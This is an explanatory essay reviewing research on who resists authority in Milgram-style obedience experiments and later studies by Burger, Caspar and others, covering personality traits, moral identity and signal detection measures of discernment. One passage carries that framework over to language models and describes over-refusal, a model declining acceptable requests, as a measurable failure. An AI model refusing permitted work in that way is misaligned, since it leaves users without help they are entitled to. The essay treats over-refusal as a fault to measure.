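# What predicts resistance to authority and escalation in people, and how resistance training compares with training models to refuse

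## How do experiments measure who refuses?

In a laboratory obedience experiment, a person in authority orders a participant to do something that appears to hurt someone else. The American psychologist Stanley Milgram ran the best-known ones at Yale University in 1961 and 1962. The orders usually escalate, with each requiring slightly more harm than the last. The obedience rate is the share of participants who follow the orders to the end of the series. A refuser is someone who stops earlier despite pressure to go on. Psychologists have studied what sets refusers apart for six decades, but there is less research on whether people can learn to refuse. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, now train their systems to decline harmful requests, and some of their methods are much like those psychologists have tried on people.

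Any comparison of refusal, between two people or between people and machines, depends on what the experimenter counts as a refusal. The main experimental designs define it differently enough to change who is classified as having refused.

### Milgram's procedure

In *Obedience to Authority* (1974), Milgram describes a session in which two men arrived at the laboratory for what a newspaper advertisement had called a study of memory and learning. One was the participant, and the other was a mild-mannered 47-year-old accountant whom Milgram had trained to play a part. An experimenter in a grey technician's coat told them the study was about the effect of punishment on learning, and had them draw slips of paper for the roles of teacher and learner. Both slips read "Teacher", so the participant always got that role. The experimenter then strapped the learner into a chair in the next room, attached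 an electrode to his wrist and took the teacher back to a shock generator.

The generator had 30 switches, from 15 volts to 450 in steps of 15. Their labels ran from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only "XXX". The teacher read out pairs of words and tested the learner's memory of them. For every wrong answer, he had to announce the voltage, give the shock and move up one switch for the next mistake. The learner followed a script, with about three wrong answers for each right one, and received no shocks. The only real shock was a 45-volt sample that the experimenter gave the teacher beforehand to make the machine believable.

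The learner's protests were recorded on tape, and each was matched to a particular switch. In the version that later researchers treat as the baseline, he grunted at 75 volts and shouted at 120 that the shocks were becoming painful. At 150 he demanded to be let out and said he refused to go on. At 180 he cried that he could not stand the pain, and by 270 he was screaming. At 300 he said he would give no more answers, and the experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer. The teacher heard nothing more from him after 330 volts.

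Milgram added these protests partly because almost every participant in pilot sessions without them went to the last switch, which left little difference between people to measure.

Whenever the teacher balked, the experimenter replied with up to four "prods", always in the same order:

1. "Please continue", or "Please go on."
2. "The experiment requires that you continue."
3. "It is absolutely essential that you continue."
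4. "You have no other choice, you must go on."

If the teacher still refused after the fourth prod, the session ended. If he continued after any prod, the experimenter started again from the first one at his next objection. Under the written procedure, a refuser is someone who kept refusing through all four prods on one occasion.

In practice the experimenter was less consistent. Kaposi, in *Please continue*, listened to the tapes of 140 sessions and found that the experimenter used the first, polite prod far more often than the other three combined, and that it almost always got the participant to continue. When the experimenter tried to argue, participants tended to leave. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) summarises the findings of other researchers who worked with the recordings and heard him go well beyond the four set phrases. The people who stopped and the people who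 did not are therefore hard to compare, because they may not have faced the same pressure.

### Turning a session into a score

Milgram scored each participant by the highest switch he pressed, from 0 to 30. Most later analyses record only whether the person reached 450 volts. Haslam and colleagues justify this on the grounds that the stopping points cluster too irregularly for an average voltage to mean much. In the baseline condition, 25 of 40 men went to the end, an obedience rate of 62.5%. The 65% that many accounts quote for the original study comes from a slightly different version, which Milgram published first, in *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963). In that version, the learner made no sound until he pounded on the wall at 300 volts, and 26 of 40 men went to the end. None of the 14 who refused stopped before the pounding.

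These rates are rough because each group had only 40 people. When Milgram ran one condition twice with the same script but different actors, 26 people obeyed the first time and 20 the second.

Haslam and colleagues count 323 obedient participants out of 740 (43.6%) across the 21 conditions in which obeying meant going to 450 volts. Most participants therefore refused at some point, contrary to what textbooks usually convey. But the pooled rate is a poor guide to how people in general behave, because it depends on which conditions Milgram ran. When participants chose the shock level themselves, 1 of 40 went to the top, compared with 37 of 40 who stayed to the end when they only read out the words and a second man pressed the switches.

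A yes-or-no score also omits much of what participants did. An observer quoted by Milgram saw a businessman become a "twitching, stuttering wreck" within 20 minutes. The man pushed his fist into his forehead and muttered "Oh God, let's stop it", but obeyed to the end. He is scored as obedient, the same as a man who pressed all 30 switches without a word. His remark was a stop attempt, meaning a participant's statement that he cannot or will not continue, whether or not it succeeds. To study how refusals fail, researchers need to count these attempts separately.

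Researchers need to observe whether people refuse, because asking them what they would do is unreliable. Milgram described the experiment to 110 people, including psychiatrists and students, and all of them predicted they would stop before the end. Fourteen Yale psychology students who were asked how other people would behave predicted, on average, that 1.2% would obey.

### Two later designs

University ethics boards no longer accept the kind of stress that Milgram's full procedure causes, so Jerry Burger used a shortened version in *Replicating Milgram* (2009). He took 70 adults through the variant in which the learner mentions heart trouble, and stopped at 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be let out. He measured whether each participant was willing to go past that point. Burger argued that this decision predicts fairly well what a participant would do in the full procedure,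 because 79% of Milgram's participants who went past 150 volts continued to 450.

Continuing past 150 volts, where Burger's shorter procedure ends, predicts full obedience fairly well for a group but less well for individuals. In Milgram's own run of the version Burger used, 33 of the 40 participants went past 150 volts and 26 reached the end. Milgram's measure gives 14 refusers. Burger's would give only seven, because it would classify the seven who stopped later as obedient. A study that uses the shorter procedure therefore identifies only early refusers, and its findings may not hold for people who take longer to stop.

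Burger also screened out volunteers who knew of Milgram's work and those whom a clinical assessment marked as likely to react badly to stress. In *Reflections on “Replicating Milgram” (Burger, 2009)*, Miller finds the 150-volt limit convincing but the screening excessive, since it removed well over half of the volunteers. If easily distressed people are also quicker to stop, the screening removes some of the differences that research on who refuses is trying to explain.

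Milgram's procedure records only one event per person, the moment of stopping, and relies on a cover story that participants may not believe. To avoid both problems, the neuroscientist Emilie Caspar used real shocks and repeated the orders many times in *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (2021). Volunteers came in pairs, signed consent forms in front of each other and took turns as "agent" and "victim". Caspar set the current for each person at a level that was mildly painful but tolerable. The agent sat alone, heard an order through headphones on each of 96 trials, and pressed SHOCK or NO SHOCK while a live video showed the victim's hand twitch. The order was to give a shock in 64 trials and not to give one in the other 32. Refusal is measured as the percentage of the 64 shock orders that the agent disobeys.

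Only 27 of about 800 volunteers had disobeyed in Caspar's earlier experiments with real shocks, so she needed a design that would produce more refusals. She kept the experimenter out of the room because Milgram had found that people disobey more when the authority is absent. She also varied whether participants earned five cents for each shock they delivered and whether they heard a scientific reason for the orders.

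This design measures disobedience more cleanly than Milgram's did, but the disobedience is milder. Nobody can doubt that the victim feels the shocks, and 64 decisions per person allow much finer comparisons than one. But the shocks do not grow stronger, the victim has agreed to them and will get a turn at the button, and no one pressures an agent who declines. Skipping a third of the shocks in this set-up is different from what Milgram's refusers did. They stopped altogether, face to face with a man telling them they had no choice. The design also still uses some deception. The orders were recordings with intercom noise added to make them sound live, and the scientific reason given to some agents was a pretext, backed up by electrodes on their fingers.

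### What counts as a predictor

A predictor is anything experimenters measure or vary that goes with a higher or lower chance of refusal, whether or not it causes the refusal. If refusers score higher than other participants on an empathy questionnaire, empathy may have made them stop. Something else, such as a religious upbringing, may have produced both the empathy and the refusal. Or people who have just refused to hurt someone might describe themselves more warmly. Caspar handed out her personality questionnaires before the session, which rules out the last explanation but not the other two.

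The correlation between sex and obedience in Milgram's data is misleading because men and women were tested under different conditions. Overall, 65% of women obeyed, compared with 42% of men, a difference too large to attribute to chance. All 40 women took part in a copy of the baseline condition, in which 62.5% of men had obeyed. The men's overall rate was lower because only men were tested in the conditions that discouraged obedience. When Haslam and colleagues adjusted for the differences between conditions, the effect of sex disappeared.

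Randomisation deals with this problem. If chance decides who gets which version of the situation, the groups will differ in upbringing, empathy and everything else only by luck, and a sizeable difference in refusal must come from the situation. Caspar randomly assigned her volunteers to the six variants of her task. Milgram came close to this by balancing his conditions for age and occupation, but he ran them one after another over ten months. His comparisons are still far stronger than any questionnaire can offer. The number who obeyed dropped from 25 of 40 to 16 when the learner moved from the next room into the teacher's room, to 12 when the teacher had to hold the learner's hand to a shock plate, and to 4 when two fellow teachers openly refused.

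Researchers cannot randomly assign people's character, so the evidence on traits will always be correlational and therefore weaker. Evidence on situations shows what changes a group's rate of obedience, but not why 16 people continued and 24 stopped in the same situation. Haslam and colleagues coded 14 features of Milgram's conditions, eight of which independently predicted obedience. By a common measure, all 14 together accounted for about 30% of the variation in who obeyed. Much of the rest presumably comes from differences between participants, what the experimenter happened to say, and luck. Some may also come from whether participants thought the shocks were real.

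### Did the participants believe it?

Milgram maintained that, with few exceptions, participants believed the shocks were real. As evidence, his 1963 paper reported their answers when asked afterwards how painful the last few shocks had been to the learner. The average answer was 13.42 on a scale that ended at 14, "extremely painful".

Gina Perry, a historian of science, found an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant Taketo Murata in the archive at Yale. It compared the shocks participants gave with how strongly they said they had believed the shocks were real. Perry and three colleagues reanalysed the material in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram’s Obedience Experiments* (2020) and found that in 18 of 23 variations, participants who fully believed they were causing pain gave lower shocks on average than those who did not. *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram’s experiments cast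 doubt on his claims* (Dolan, 2019) reports that the data came from 656 questionnaires and quotes Perry's estimate that believers were two and a half times as likely to defy the experimenter. According to Gizmodo, Milgram put the share of believers at 75%, while Perry puts it at about half.

Perry draws the hopeful conclusion that people who thought the man was suffering mostly tried to spare him. The pattern across 18 variations makes it unlikely that one or two implausible set-ups produced the whole effect. But participants reported their beliefs after the session, when anyone who had just pressed the 450-volt switch had good reason to say he had never been fooled. An earlier study of 91 recorded conversations, which Dolan also describes, found that most obedient participants justified themselves in this way. Those conversations took place immediately after the sessions, so participants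 had not had years to rework their memories, but they could still have made a quick excuse. At least some of the disbelief they reported may therefore have been a result of obeying rather than a cause of it.

In *True believers*, Doris, Niemi and Machery (2024) argue against what they call the incredulity hypothesis, the view that participants generally did not believe the shocks were real. They argue that it explains neither the behaviour in Milgram's experiments and their many replications nor participants' own reports of the experience. An older defence of Milgram is that participants sweated and trembled, which they would have had no reason to do if they knew the shocks were fake. Caspar notes the reply that people also showed bodily signs of stress in a virtual-reality version of the experiment, although the victim was plainly a computer figure.

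The two camps disagree less than it seems. Doris and colleagues argue against the claim that most participants disbelieved the cover story, while Perry's data support a narrower claim, that belief varied and participants who believed the story were more likely to refuse. I think this narrower claim is hard to dismiss, though it proves nothing about any single participant.

Some of Milgram's obedient participants doubted the cover story and were not willing to hurt anyone, so his obedience rates overstate that willingness by an amount nobody can now determine. A trait that makes people more likely to believe the cover story could also be mistaken for one that makes them refuse. Comparisons between experimental conditions are open to the same doubt, because Haslam and colleagues point to notes in which Milgram suggests that some conditions were hard to take seriously.

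### Refusing the right things

An obedience rate also doesn't measure whether a refuser can tell a wrongful order from a proper one. Among the 27 people who disobeyed in Caspar's earlier experiments, 21 declined to give shocks, three gave shocks after being ordered not to, and three did the opposite of every order. Someone who always does the opposite would refuse every harmful order, and so would seem to be acting on principle in Milgram's baseline condition, which included no proper orders to refuse.

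The ability to refuse what one should refuse while accepting what one should accept is discernment. Measuring it takes two numbers. Let H be the share of wrongful orders that a person refuses, and F the share of proper orders that the same person refuses. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that deals with telling signals from noise, combines them as follows:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

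The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1, and 16% gives about −1. The formulas assume that every order seems more or less wrong to a person, who refuses when that impression passes a threshold, c. They also assume that these impressions form a bell curve around one average for proper orders and around a higher average for wrongful orders. The distance between the two averages is d', so a larger d' means better discernment. A positive c means the person leans towards compliance, and a negative c means they lean towards refusal.

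In a hypothetical case, a person refuses 60% of wrongful orders and 10% of proper ones before training, and 80% and 30% afterwards.

| | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 10% | 0.25 | −1.28 | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| After training | 80% | 30% | 0.84 | −0.52 | 1.37 | −0.16 |

After the training, the person is readier to refuse any order and tells the two kinds of order apart slightly less well. Reporting only H would make the training look successful. If the training had lowered the threshold without changing discernment, F would have risen to about 24%. The fall in d' is small, though, and depends on the bell-curve assumption, since the simple difference between H and F is 50 percentage points both before and after training.

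The choice of proper orders also matters. In two of Milgram's conditions, outside the pool of 21, obeying the experimenter meant stopping before 450 volts. All 40 participants obeyed, so F was zero. But an order to stop hurting someone is about the easiest proper order to follow, and Caspar's 32 orders not to shock are just as easy. A harder test would use orders that are unpleasant but right, such as telling a trainee nurse to give a painful injection that the patient needs.

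A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce fitting replies to users' messages, and a refusal is a reply that declines the user's request. Evaluators can count a model's refusals in the same way, by sending it a set of harmful requests and a set of acceptable ones. H is the share of harmful requests it declines, and F is the share of acceptable requests it declines. A high F indicates over-refusal, which means declining requests that the model should have accepted.

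## Do refusers differ in personality, attitudes to authority or felt responsibility?

In the summer of 1961, Milgram and his research assistant Alan Elms watched about 100 participants through two-way mirrors and competed to predict who would refuse. Elms (2009) recalls in *Obedience Lite* that they learned to spot moments after which a participant would probably obey to the end, but that their predictions never became fully accurate.

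Several months after the sessions, Elms invited 40 of the men back to Yale for about two hours each of interviews and personality tests, to look for differences between obedient men and refusers. He chose extreme cases: 20 who had obeyed to the end in conditions that gave them the strongest reasons to stop, and 20 who had refused in conditions that made it easiest to go on. The two groups did not differ significantly on any standard scale of the MMPI, a questionnaire that clinicians use to look for psychological disorders. But according to *Personality Predicts Obedience in a Milgram Paradigm* (Bègue, Beauvois and colleagues, 2015), the obedient men scored higher on a scale of social responsibility and on the F-scale, a 1950 questionnaire that measures authoritarian attitudes such as submission to leaders and hostility towards people who break with convention.

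Elms and Milgram published these results in 1966. Comparing extremes makes a difference easier to detect but also makes it look larger than it would among ordinary participants. The men also filled in the questionnaires knowing what they had done. Milgram was not satisfied with the findings, and wrote in 1974 that he was certain obedience had some basis in personality, "but I know we have not found it".

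### Agreeable and conscientious people

Bègue and colleagues studied people who had given what they thought were electric shocks on a television quiz. A polling company had recruited 80 adults from the Paris area to try out a pilot episode. Each participant questioned a contestant, who was secretly working for the researchers, and had to shock him for every wrong answer, starting at 20 volts and rising in steps of 20 to 460. A national television weather presenter hosted the show and urged on anyone who hesitated, if necessary by asking what the audience would think. In the standard version, 81% of participants went to the end. The researchers also ran several variants, including one in which a production assistant rushed on stage to object.

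Eight months later, the researchers phoned participants with what they presented as an opinion poll. The 66 who took part rated how well 40 adjectives described them. The researchers used these ratings to score them on the "Big Five", five broad dimensions that many psychologists use to describe personality. People who had given stronger shocks scored higher on agreeableness (being cooperative and avoiding upsetting others), with a correlation of .26, and on conscientiousness (being disciplined and dutiful), with a correlation of .34. Bègue and colleagues had expected both results, because people with these traits try to do what others expect of them. Extraversion, neuroticism and openness were practically unrelated to shock strength.

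A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means knowing one measure does not help predict the other. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with the other. Agreeableness therefore accounts for about 7% of the differences in shock level (.26 × .26) and conscientiousness for about 12%. If both measures followed a bell curve, a correlation of .26 would mean that 58% of the more agreeable half of participants gave above-average shocks, compared with 42% of the less agreeable half. This tendency is noticeable in a group but is of little use for identifying individual refusers.

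With only 66 people, even these figures are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, runs from .03 to .47 for agreeableness and from .11 to .54 for conscientiousness. Agreeableness could account for a fifth of the variation or almost none. A study of this size would detect a true correlation of .26 only slightly more than half the time, so a failure to replicate the result with a similar sample would be weak evidence against the correlation.

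Bègue and colleagues cite an estimate that the situational variables in Milgram's experiments had effects equivalent to correlations of .30 to .40. On those figures, conscientiousness, with a correlation of .34, matters about as much as the situation. But the size of a situational effect depends on how much the experimenter varies the conditions, and Milgram's conditions produced anything from almost total obedience to almost none. Short questionnaires measure traits with considerable error, which weakens their correlations with other measures. Correcting for that error would raise the correlation for conscientiousness to about .40.

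One plausible explanation is that agreeable people find it harder to defy someone to their face. Milgram noticed that his participants dreaded seeming rude to the experimenter. Another possibility is that people who had given a man 460 volts on stage preferred afterwards to think of themselves as kind and dutiful. Bègue and colleagues think the show is unlikely to have changed people's personality scores, which tend to be stable over time, but they can't rule it out.

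The same phone call included questions about politics. Participants who placed themselves further to the left had given weaker shocks, with a correlation of .32 between shock level and a more right-wing position. Bègue and colleagues also report that women who had taken part in strikes or occupations, or might do so, gave weaker shocks. This second result is hard to interpret because activists get higher scores under the scoring system they describe, so the positive correlation they report (.38) would mean that activist women gave stronger shocks.

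*To Defy or Not to Defy* (2012), a study by Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange that Bègue and colleagues cite, found that none of the standard personality measures distinguished people who obeyed an unethical request from those who disobeyed. Participants could obey the request, refuse it or report it. The result counts against the idea that some people are refusers by temperament, whatever the request. It is weaker evidence against the French result, because the task was not modelled on Milgram's, and agreeableness may matter more when an authority is present and urging people on.

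In his shortened version of Milgram's experiment, Burger measured empathic concern (a tendency to feel for people in trouble) and desire for control (how much someone likes to be in charge of events in their life). Empathic participants showed reluctance earlier, but they were no more likely to stop. Refusers scored higher on desire for control in the basic version, but not in the version where a second teacher refused first.

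In a study by Polish psychologists, participants' general level of empathy made no difference to obedience, which is surprising because caring about the victim ought to help people refuse. Obedience did fall when the researchers led participants to believe that the victim shared their values. Le and Caspar (2026), who describe this work in *The Effect of Experimenter Identification on (Dis)Obedience and Its Mechanisms*, suggest that highly empathic people may feel for the experimenter as well as for the victim.

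### Attitudes to authority

The attitude that Elms and Milgram identified in 1966 has a better record of predicting refusal than any of these personality traits. Most of the recent evidence comes from Emilie Caspar's group, which has run versions of its 96-trial electric-shock task with several very different samples.

Before the task, the 179 volunteers in Caspar's 2021 study filled in questionnaires including the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much weight people give to harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity when they judge right and wrong. This is different from moral identity, which is how important being moral is to a person's self-image. Caspar, Gishoma and Magalhaes de Saldanha da Gama (2022), in *On the cognitive mechanisms supporting prosocial disobedience in a post-genocidal context*, tested 144 Rwandans born after the 1994 genocide, half of them in Rwanda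 and half in Belgium. Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, compared 53 Belgian officer cadets with 56 civilians in a brain scanner. Le and Caspar tested 70 people of various nationalities in the Belgian city of Ghent.

The table shows how two measures were related to the share of shock orders people refused. A negative number means people with higher scores refused less often.

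| Sample | Deference to authority | When measured | Felt responsibility (always measured afterwards) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 179 volunteers in Belgium | −.26 | Before the task | .30 |
| 144 Rwandans | −.22, with six other predictors held constant | After the task | .27 |
| 53 officer cadets | – | – | .29 and .31, in two runs |
| 70 people in Ghent | −.41 and −.42, on two questionnaires | Before giving shocks for some, afterwards for others | .28, not significant after correction for multiple tests |

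The 2021 correlation of −.26 is the most trustworthy figure for deference, because it comes from the largest sample and Caspar collected the answers before anyone had received an order. Its 95% interval runs from about −.12 to −.39. The Ghent correlation of −.41 is compatible with this result, because with 70 people the true value could be anywhere from about −.19 to −.59.

The questionnaire that predicts refusal changes from study to study, so the pattern is less consistent than it looks in the table. In the 2021 study, the authority scale of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire predicted refusal, while a separate questionnaire on submission to authority showed no clear relationship. In the Rwandan study, the submission questionnaire predicted refusal and the authority scale did not stand out. Giving people several overlapping questionnaires creates several chances to find a link, so some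 of the agreement between these studies may be luck. The strongest trait correlation in 2021 was with purity, a concern with decency and self-restraint (−.30), but purity did not stand out in either later study.

The Rwandan figure is also hard to interpret because Caspar and colleagues analysed the participants tested in Rwanda together with those tested in Belgium. They did this because only 10 of the 72 people in Rwanda had refused any order to give a shock. Participants in Rwanda refused 3.7% of these orders, compared with 36.3% in Belgium, and they also scored higher on deference to authority. Anything that differed between the countries would therefore appear to predict refusal, even if it made no difference among people in the same country. The difference in refusal between the countries is much larger than the effect of any trait, but it could have many causes. For example, all but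 four of the participants in Rwanda were men, and they took orders from a white foreign researcher.

Officer cadets, who might be expected to respect authority more than most people, refused slightly less often than civilians. The civilians came from an earlier study by the same team, *When the brain says "No!"* (Tricoche, Rovai and Caspar, 2024). In pilot sessions for that study, nobody refused any orders in the scanner, so the researchers began telling participants explicitly that they did not have to obey. They told the cadets this too, and every cadet refused at least one order. Six refused more than 90% of the orders to shock.

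The comparison between cadets and civilians isn't quite fair. Civilians kept the five cents they earned for each shock, but cadets can't earn extra money during working hours, so theirs went to an organisation of their choice, and a cadet could tell himself that each shock raised money for a good cause. Cadets were also less likely than civilians to give a shock when ordered not to, although the difference was just short of statistically significant. Overall, cadets leaned more towards following both kinds of order, which doesn't mean they were worse at telling a harmful order from a harmless one.

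Despite these problems, deference to authority is the only trait in this research that has repeatedly been linked to less refusal. Studies using different questionnaires found the link in both Milgram's and Caspar's participants, and the political result from the French game show is consistent with this. But Bègue and colleagues note that some studies of authoritarianism have found no link, and nearly all the recent positive results come from one research group. The effect is also modest, since the best estimate, −.26, accounts for about 7% of the variation in refusal, as little as agreeableness did. The evidence that agreeableness and conscientiousness are related to refusal comes mainly from 66 people, and the evidence that empathic people refuse more is weak.

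### Felt responsibility

Felt responsibility correlates with refusal at around .3 in all four samples. Milgram would have predicted this, because he thought that people who obey enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else's will and hand over responsibility for what they do. On this theory, people who keep their sense of responsibility find it easier to refuse.

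But Caspar's group asked about responsibility only after the task. By then, participants who had given 60 shocks had a motive to say that the experimenter was responsible, while those who had refused them all did not. Caspar and colleagues give this warning themselves. Feeling responsible may also simply be accurate, because someone who refuses an order has made that decision alone. In either case, refusing would produce the feeling of responsibility rather than result from it.

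Le and Caspar cite an experiment by other researchers in which participants received orders to kill live insects. Those who obeyed still reported feeling highly responsible, which shows that obedient people don't always deny responsibility. The finding does not show that feeling responsible makes anyone refuse.

The same doubt applies to guilt and to the reasons refusers gave. Cadets who refused more orders said they had felt worse about giving shocks (correlations of .47 and .59 in the two runs) and sorrier (.54 and .65). Among the 108 people in Caspar's 2021 study who said they had disobeyed on purpose, those who refused more orders also gave more weight to moral reasons (.55). These correlations are about twice as large as those for deference to authority, but they come from people explaining what they had just done, and someone who had refused only two of 64 orders would have found it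 hard to claim a firm moral principle.

The researchers also measured indirectly how much people feel in control of an action, to avoid relying on self-reports. Each button press led to a tone a fraction of a second later, and participants estimated the delay. People tend to judge the delay as shorter when they have acted voluntarily, so shorter estimates indicate a stronger sense of control. The results conflict. Cadets who gave shorter estimates overall refused more often, but their estimates were longer when they refused than when they obeyed. Le and Caspar found shorter estimates when people refused an order to shock than when they obeyed one. In the Rwandan study, 78 of the 144 participants could not tell the delays apart well enough for the researchers to use their data.

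Brain responses are also hard to fake. Caspar and colleagues found that people who had refused more often showed stronger brain responses to the victim's pain. They measured these responses at the end of the session, while participants watched a computer give a fixed number of shocks. By then, obedient participants had seen the victim's hand twitch dozens of times, far more than those who refused most, so their weaker response could partly come from having got used to the sight.

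Ghent University's *The brains of genocide perpetrators and rescuers analysed* (2026) describes research that compared people by how they had acted outside the laboratory. The participants were Rwandans who had taken part in the 1994 genocide, stood by, or defied orders and saved others. An experimenter ordered them to take money from another person. Rescuers' brains responded more strongly to that person's sadness than those of the other two groups, and stronger responses were associated with more refusal. Former perpetrators were more likely to obey harmful orders and felt less responsible.

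These differences match what people had done in real life, a link that the questionnaires in the student samples can't show. But the researchers measured them three decades after the genocide, and having saved or killed people may have changed how someone reacts to suffering and authority. More than half of the participants refused harmful orders, compared with almost none of the young Rwandans in earlier work. Emilie Caspar, who led the research, takes this as a sign that obedience is not a fixed trait.

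### Do people obey because they share the cause?

In Caspar's 2021 study, participants refused less often when they heard a scientific reason for the orders or were paid for each shock. Those who heard a reason refused 20% of the orders to shock, compared with 43% among those who heard none. Those who earned five cents per shock refused 25%, compared with 45% among those who earned nothing extra. Each change accounted for 7 to 8% of the variation in refusal, about as much as attitudes to authority. Because participants were randomly assigned to these conditions, the results are much better evidence of cause and effect than the link with attitudes. Payment may not reduce refusal everywhere, however, since it made no clear difference in the Rwandan study.

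The theory of "engaged followership" would explain why a scientific reason has such an effect. In *Working Toward the Experimenter* (2012), Stephen Reicher, Alexander Haslam and Joanne Smith argue that Milgram's participants continued because they identified with the experimenter and with science, and believed they were helping with something worthwhile, rather than because they were blindly obeying orders. On this account, those who identified more with the learner stopped. This would explain why the polite first prod worked so much better than the later ones, which sounded more like orders. It would also explain why refusal rose when the learner was in the same room, since seeing him makes it easier to take his side.

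To test the theory, Reicher and colleagues asked social psychologists and psychology students to estimate how strongly participants would identify with the experimenter in each version of Milgram's study. Obedience tended to be higher in the versions with higher estimates. Le and Caspar object that the raters knew they were rating Milgram's research, and that the researchers had told them identification with the experimenter was high in the original version.

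Later experiments tested people's own behaviour. According to PsyPost's *New psychology research adds another twist to Stanley Milgram's famous obedience findings*, participants were somewhat more likely to complete a task if they thought it would advance neuroscience rather than social science. The effect was smaller in a general sample than among postgraduates. Other studies of this kind had participants match insulting adjectives to pictures of people, which Le and Caspar consider far less serious than giving someone a shock.

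Caspar's group tested the theory with shocks and found little support for it. In 2021, how often people refused was unrelated to how strongly they identified with the experimenter or with the victim. In 2026, Le and Caspar split their 70 participants into two groups by how strongly they identified with the experimenter, and the groups refused about equally often.

Defenders of the theory can reasonably reply that Le and Caspar measured identification after the task, although the theory holds that it comes first and leads to obedience. Their sample was also small for this question. They had planned it to detect a difference as large as the one between Rwandans tested in the two countries, and few psychological effects are that big. Splitting people into two groups at the midpoint lost more information. Their data are still compatible with a difference of nearly half a standard deviation, about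 the size of the effect of deference to authority in 2021. Le and Caspar acknowledge the limits of the split but defend the timing, arguing that people can't meaningfully identify with an experimenter they have barely met.

The questionnaire may also be the wrong test. It includes statements such as "I feel strong ties with this experimenter", and someone can care about science without feeling close to the person running the study. Of the 70 people in 2021 who said they had not disobeyed on purpose, 31 said they had obeyed for the sake of the research, 31 that they were respecting authority, and 17 that the shocks were tolerable (some gave more than one reason). These answers came afterwards and may be justifications too. But together with the effect of giving people a scientific reason, they suggest that a worthwhile purpose helps to keep people obeying.

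Even the Rwandan results, which Caspar treats as evidence against the theory, fit it better than she allows. Participants in Rwanda identified more with the experimenter than those in Belgium did and refused far less, as the theory predicts. But the two groups differed in so many other ways that this comparison proves little. Le and Caspar also report that identification no longer predicted obedience once they accounted for other factors.

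The theory also gives the victim a larger role than these tests do. *The Psychology of a New Obedience Paradigm*, Lawfare's review of a book by Caspar, points out that she leaves out Haslam, Loughnan and Perry's analysis of Milgram's conditions. They concluded that the relationship between teacher and learner matters about as much as the one between teacher and experimenter. In Caspar's task, the victim has agreed to the shocks, so participants may have less reason to take the victim's side.

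In a recent experiment by the Polish psychologists Tomasz Grzyb, Dariusz Doliński and colleagues, participants who thought they were helping science obeyed as often as those who thought they were taking part in a commercial marketing test. This result is harder for defenders of the theory to answer. They could reply that people identify with whatever project they have agreed to help with, and Le and Caspar accept that this is possible. But if identifying with any project is enough, the theory no longer explains why giving people a scientific reason should matter, and it is hard to think of a result that would count against it.

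## Does moral identity predict refusal?

People may keep obeying partly because they identify with an experiment, and identifying with moral values might help them stop. But moral identity is how important being moral is to someone's self-image, whatever they count as moral. Smith (2014) points out that people who treat authority as a moral value see obedience and deference as right conduct, which can be dangerous for outsiders who come into conflict with them. Someone with a strong moral identity could therefore obey because they think obeying is right.

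### Measuring moral identity

Most researchers now measure moral identity with a questionnaire that Aquino and Reed developed in *The Self-Importance of Moral Identity* (2002). They asked 228 business students to list the traits of a moral person and kept the nine that at least 30% mentioned: caring, compassionate, fair, friendly, generous, helpful, hardworking, honest and kind. People who take the questionnaire picture someone with these traits and then rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

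Five of the statements measure internalisation, the private part of moral identity, which is how much the traits matter to a person's sense of self (e.g. "I strongly desire to have these characteristics"). The other five measure symbolisation, the public part, which is how far people show the traits to others (e.g. "I often wear clothes that identify me as having these characteristics"). Researchers still use both parts. For example, *Who Cares More About Having Moral Traits* (2026) compares them by gender, age and culture across 67 countries.

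Internalisation scores are of limited use for telling people apart, because almost everyone scores high and a person's score is only a rough guide to their score a month later. A group of 347 university alumni averaged 4.6 out of 5, with a standard deviation of only 0.4. When 148 students retook the questionnaire after four to six weeks, their two internalisation scores correlated at only .49. Aquino and Reed take this as a sign that the importance of moral identity changes with the context.

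People may also exaggerate how much they value moral traits. Bock and Tufte (2023) list social desirability, the wish to give answers that look good, as the first limitation of existing measures, and the nine traits include nothing that a respondent could admit to valuing more than kindness or honesty. Aquino and Reed found that both parts of their scale correlated weakly with a measure of how much people try to make a good impression (.18 for internalisation and .26 for symbolisation). But internalisation also correlated at .33 with a measure that is harder to fake, a reaction-time test of how closely people associate themselves with moral traits.

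People who score high on moral identity may not refuse more often. The list of traits leaves out courage and independence, and it includes "friendly", "helpful" and "hardworking", which are close to agreeableness and conscientiousness, the two traits associated with stronger shocks on the French game show. Someone who badly wants to be helpful might keep pressing switches to avoid letting the host down.

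### Why a moral self-image might lead to refusal

The usual argument that people with a strong moral identity would refuse assumes that people want their actions to fit their self-image. An order to hurt someone then creates a conflict, because obeying means doing something a caring or fair person would not do, while refusing means defying someone who seems entitled to give orders. The more central morality is to a person's self-image, the harder it is for them to obey. Refusing ends the conflict because they no longer have to act against that self-image.

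Instead of refusing, a participant can justify continuing by deciding that the shocks are milder than they sound, that the experimenter will answer for them, or that a decent person keeps a promise to help with research. Moral identity favours refusal only if it makes such excuses harder to accept. Hertz and Krettenauer (2016), in *Does moral identity effectively predict moral behavior*, cite research suggesting that it does. They also describe work on moral hypocrisy, which suggests that many people mainly want to appear moral without making the sacrifices that acting morally requires. In an obedience experiment, such people would look for excuses like these.

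Götz, Mitschke and Eder (2023), in *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority*, studied the conflict people feel about obeying, using the insect-killing experiments that Le and Caspar cite. An experimenter told participants to drop seven live beetles, one at a time, into what looked like an electric coffee grinder and to press the button. A hidden compartment kept the beetles safe. Across two experiments, 44 of the 54 people given a plain order obeyed, compared with 18 of the 52 reminded that the decision was theirs. Both groups felt more tense and less pleased after this task than after grinding coffee beans.

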